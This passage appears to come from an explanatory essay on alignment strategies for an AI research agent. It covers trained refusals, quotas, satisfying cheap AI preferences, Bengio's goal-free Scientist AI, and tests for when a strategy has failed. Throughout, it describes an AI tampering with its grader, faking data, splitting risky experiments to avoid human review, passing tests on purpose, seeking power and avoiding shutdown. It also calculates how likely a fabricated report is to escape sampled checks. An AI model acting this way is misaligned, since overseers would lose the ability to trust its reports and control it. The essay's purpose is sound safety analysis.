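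Carlsmith argues that such motives tolerate errors better. He imagines an AI that has learned "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it in some other cases. This AI is dangerous only if it meets one of those cases when it could do serious harm, and the difference leads it to do so. Programs that recognise cats in photographs also work differently from human vision, and people can fool them with specially altered images, but they can still be reliable on new photographs. He thinks refusing dishonest actions is a similar task. A slightly wrong concept of a cat would be much more likely to cause failure if the task were to design the most cat-like object possible.

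But a capable AI will search hard for ways to do its job, and it may find harmful plans that it fails to reject. Suppose an AI rejects every plan that fails its test for honesty and then picks the most successful of the rest. If the test wrongly passes one harmful plan in 10,000, an AI that considers 100 harmful plans has at most a 1% chance of finding one that passes. An AI that considers a million harmful plans can expect to find 100 that pass, and it will use one if it works better than the harmless plans. Carlsmith regards this problem, known as the nearest unblocked neighbour, as one of the two biggest for his approach.

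The other question is how much weight to give the refusals. If they have too little, the AI will override them when enough is at stake, but too much may make it too cautious to be useful. Carlsmith would therefore also restrict what the AI can do. If seizing power is difficult and likely to fail, even moderate reluctance may outweigh what the AI would gain by trying.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that good behaviour in training will carry over to a superintelligence, which would constantly face situations unlike those in its training because it would be more intelligent and have more options. Carlsmith replies that an AI need not gain intelligence and options at the same time. Developers could make it more capable while it has no dangerous options, train and test it again, and only then give it more freedom. He adds that current models behave fairly well in many new situations, and that these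 successes should count as evidence if their failures do.

Carlsmith wrote this before the attack on Hugging Face. The attack fits his observation that misbehaving models have mostly pursued goals that people can recognise, in this case a passing score. But it counts against his hope that AIs which follow instructions about as reliably as current models would be safe enough to do a great deal of useful work. He also calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are smarter than humans and have strange drives, and he wants any period of doing so to be short.

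With this strategy, the company would train the research agent to treat discovery as an assignment. The agent would look for a cheaper catalyst if someone told it to, and would stop halfway if someone told it to. An order to make as many discoveries as possible in ten years would bring back much of the original problem, because safety would then depend on the agent's refusals and on the limits on what it could do.

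### Limiting the drive

The company could also let the agent want discoveries but limit how far it goes to get them. The simplest limit is a quota. If the agent earns points only for its first ten findings each month, it has no reason to look for an eleventh. It could still keep checking that it had met the quota, like the agent that kept rechecking its 32 paperclips, but a small penalty for using resources would prevent this. Suppose meeting the quota is worth 10 points and each check deducts 0.001 points. Once the chance of a mistake is below 1 in 10,000, the expected gain from another check is smaller than the penalty.

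Shrinking a novelty bonus during training suits an agent that explores to do some other job. The research agent's job is to find new things, so it would still be rewarded for finding them after the bonus was gone. It could also keep a preference for novelty that it learned early in training.

Simulation makes exploration safer, because the agent can cause explosions in a simulated laboratory without hurting anyone. But a simulator contains only the chemistry its programmers put in, and the most important findings are likely to involve chemistry they left out. A novelty bonus might even draw the agent to the simulator's bugs, which would be unfamiliar but teach it nothing about chemistry.

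The last option is for the agent to ask a person before a risky trial. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, leaves all its exploration to a mentor, but a busy laboratory might prefer to have the agent ask only when the chance of serious harm is above 1 in 100,000. If the agent plans 1,000 experiments a day and 1% exceed that limit, someone has to review ten a day, which is manageable.

This rule relies on the agent's own estimate of the risk, and an agent eager for findings has a reason to underestimate it. The agent could also split an experiment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster into twenty steps with a 1 in 200,000 chance each, and never have to ask. An estimate from a separate system with no interest in the findings would be safer.

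### Giving an AI what it wants

Some unintended motives may be easier to satisfy than to remove. In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026), the AI safety organisation Redwood Research proposes satisfying such motives, which it compares to hunger. Almost anyone would steal if they had no other way to eat, but hunger doesn't stop people from being good when food is easy to get. Likewise, an AI that wants a high score might have little reason to cheat if it got one anyway.

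The developers would first offer the AI choices between a guaranteed payment and a gamble on something better, to find out what it wants and how much of it is enough. They would then pay it that amount for every task unless they caught it undermining their control. They might add a small bonus for good work.

Suppose the research agent cares only about its score, which runs from 0 to 1, and expects 0.4 for honest work. Tampering with the grader would give it a score of 1 if the tampering worked and 0 if anyone noticed. The agent should tamper whenever its chance of success is above 40%. If the company guarantees a score of 0.95 for any honest report, even one that found nothing, the agent should tamper only when its chance is above 95%. But the agent has to believe the promise. If it thinks there is a 50% chance the company will break its word and give it a score of 0, the threshold falls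 to 47.5%.

The guarantee could make the agent safer and also improve the research, because the agent would have no reason to make a failed experiment look successful. But the agent might also try less hard for the same reason.

The danger is more serious if the AI also has motives that are harder to satisfy. If 90% of its motivation is to score well and 10% is to gain power, satisfying its desire to score well could leave its behavior driven by the desire for power. Redwood Research thinks the method would probably be a bad idea in that case. It also does not expect the method to restrain an AI vastly more powerful than humanity.

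It may also be hard to find out what an AI wants. When the proposal's author offered Claude Opus 4.6 a choice of payments, it generally denied having preferences of its own. A research agent that wanted knowledge for its own sake would pose a different problem, because it might never have enough. If an agent wanted compression progress, the company could pay it with a stream of encrypted zeros, which cost almost nothing to produce, but the agent would always prefer a longer stream.

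### Building a predictor without goals

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues want to avoid giving an AI any goals. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they propose Scientist AI, a system that only answers questions. It produces theories about how the world works and uses them to calculate how likely each possible answer is. They intend it not to prefer any state of the world or make long-term plans.

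A system that learns to predict accurately might still learn to make its predictions come true. Suppose a bank has a 50% chance of failing, but a public forecast of 90% would cause a panic and raise the chance to 90%. The penalty used in pretraining is 1 bit for a forecast of 50% that causes no panic, but averages only 0.47 bits for the forecast of 90%. The forecast of 90% scores better because the panic it causes makes the outcome easier to predict.

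Bengio's design therefore requires what *AI Safety* calls consequence-invariant training. The system can forecast how an action would change the world, but causing that change does not improve its training score. One way to achieve this would be to score the system only on events that its forecasts could not have affected. The design also separates the facts in human writing from the writers' preferences and attempts to persuade, so that the system does not imitate the writers and pick up their drives. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) sets out requirements for training such a system and gives separate arguments for its accuracy and its safety.

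A chemist could use Scientist AI instead of the research agent, asking it how likely each theory is and what each experiment would probably show. If two theories are equally likely and an experiment would settle which is right, its result gives 1 bit of information. A program can calculate this without wanting to know the answer, which supports Soares's claim that a mind can investigate well without being curious. The chemist would still choose the questions and decide which answers are worth the effort.

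A short program could take over her part by asking for the most informative experiment, having robots carry it out, feeding the result back and repeating. The predictor would be the same, but the system as a whole would act like a knowledge-seeking agent, with the same reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. Bengio and his colleagues accept that agency comes in degrees, and consider how Scientist AI could acquire it by accident or because someone modified it. Competition would encourage people to modify it, since a laboratory that waits for a chemist to approve each experiment will be slower than one that doesn't.

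Scientist AI could also check another agent's actions. In an example from *AI Safety*, an agent proposes to install a software patch, and the predictor would forecast the likely consequences. In the chemistry laboratory, it could provide the separate risk estimate used to decide when the research agent has to ask a person.

### What would show that a strategy had failed?

The company could try each strategy on the research agent and look for particular signs of failure:

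| Strategy | Test | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like drives | Let it find an error in the work of someone whose approval it wants, when nobody else would notice | It keeps quiet |
| Following instructions | Tell it to stop just before an important result, or forbid one harmful method | It carries on, or finds another method that does the same harm |
| Limiting the drive | Let it fill its quota and leave the laboratory free | It keeps experimenting, or splits up risky experiments so that it need not ask |
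| Satisfying cheap preferences | Guarantee its score, then give it an easy chance to fake data | It fakes the data, or its honest work gets much worse |
| A predictor without goals | Compare forecasts that could affect events with similar ones that could not | The forecasts that could affect events lean towards answers that make themselves come true |

An agent that recognised these tests could pass them on purpose. Carlsmith suggests making this harder by checking a random sample of an AI's real work, so that the AI cannot tell which cases people will look at. Suppose the company checks 5% of the research agent's reports and recognises every fabrication it checks. An agent that fabricates 100 reports has only a 0.6% chance of escaping notice, but an agent that needs just one fabricated report to get what it wants has a 95% chance.
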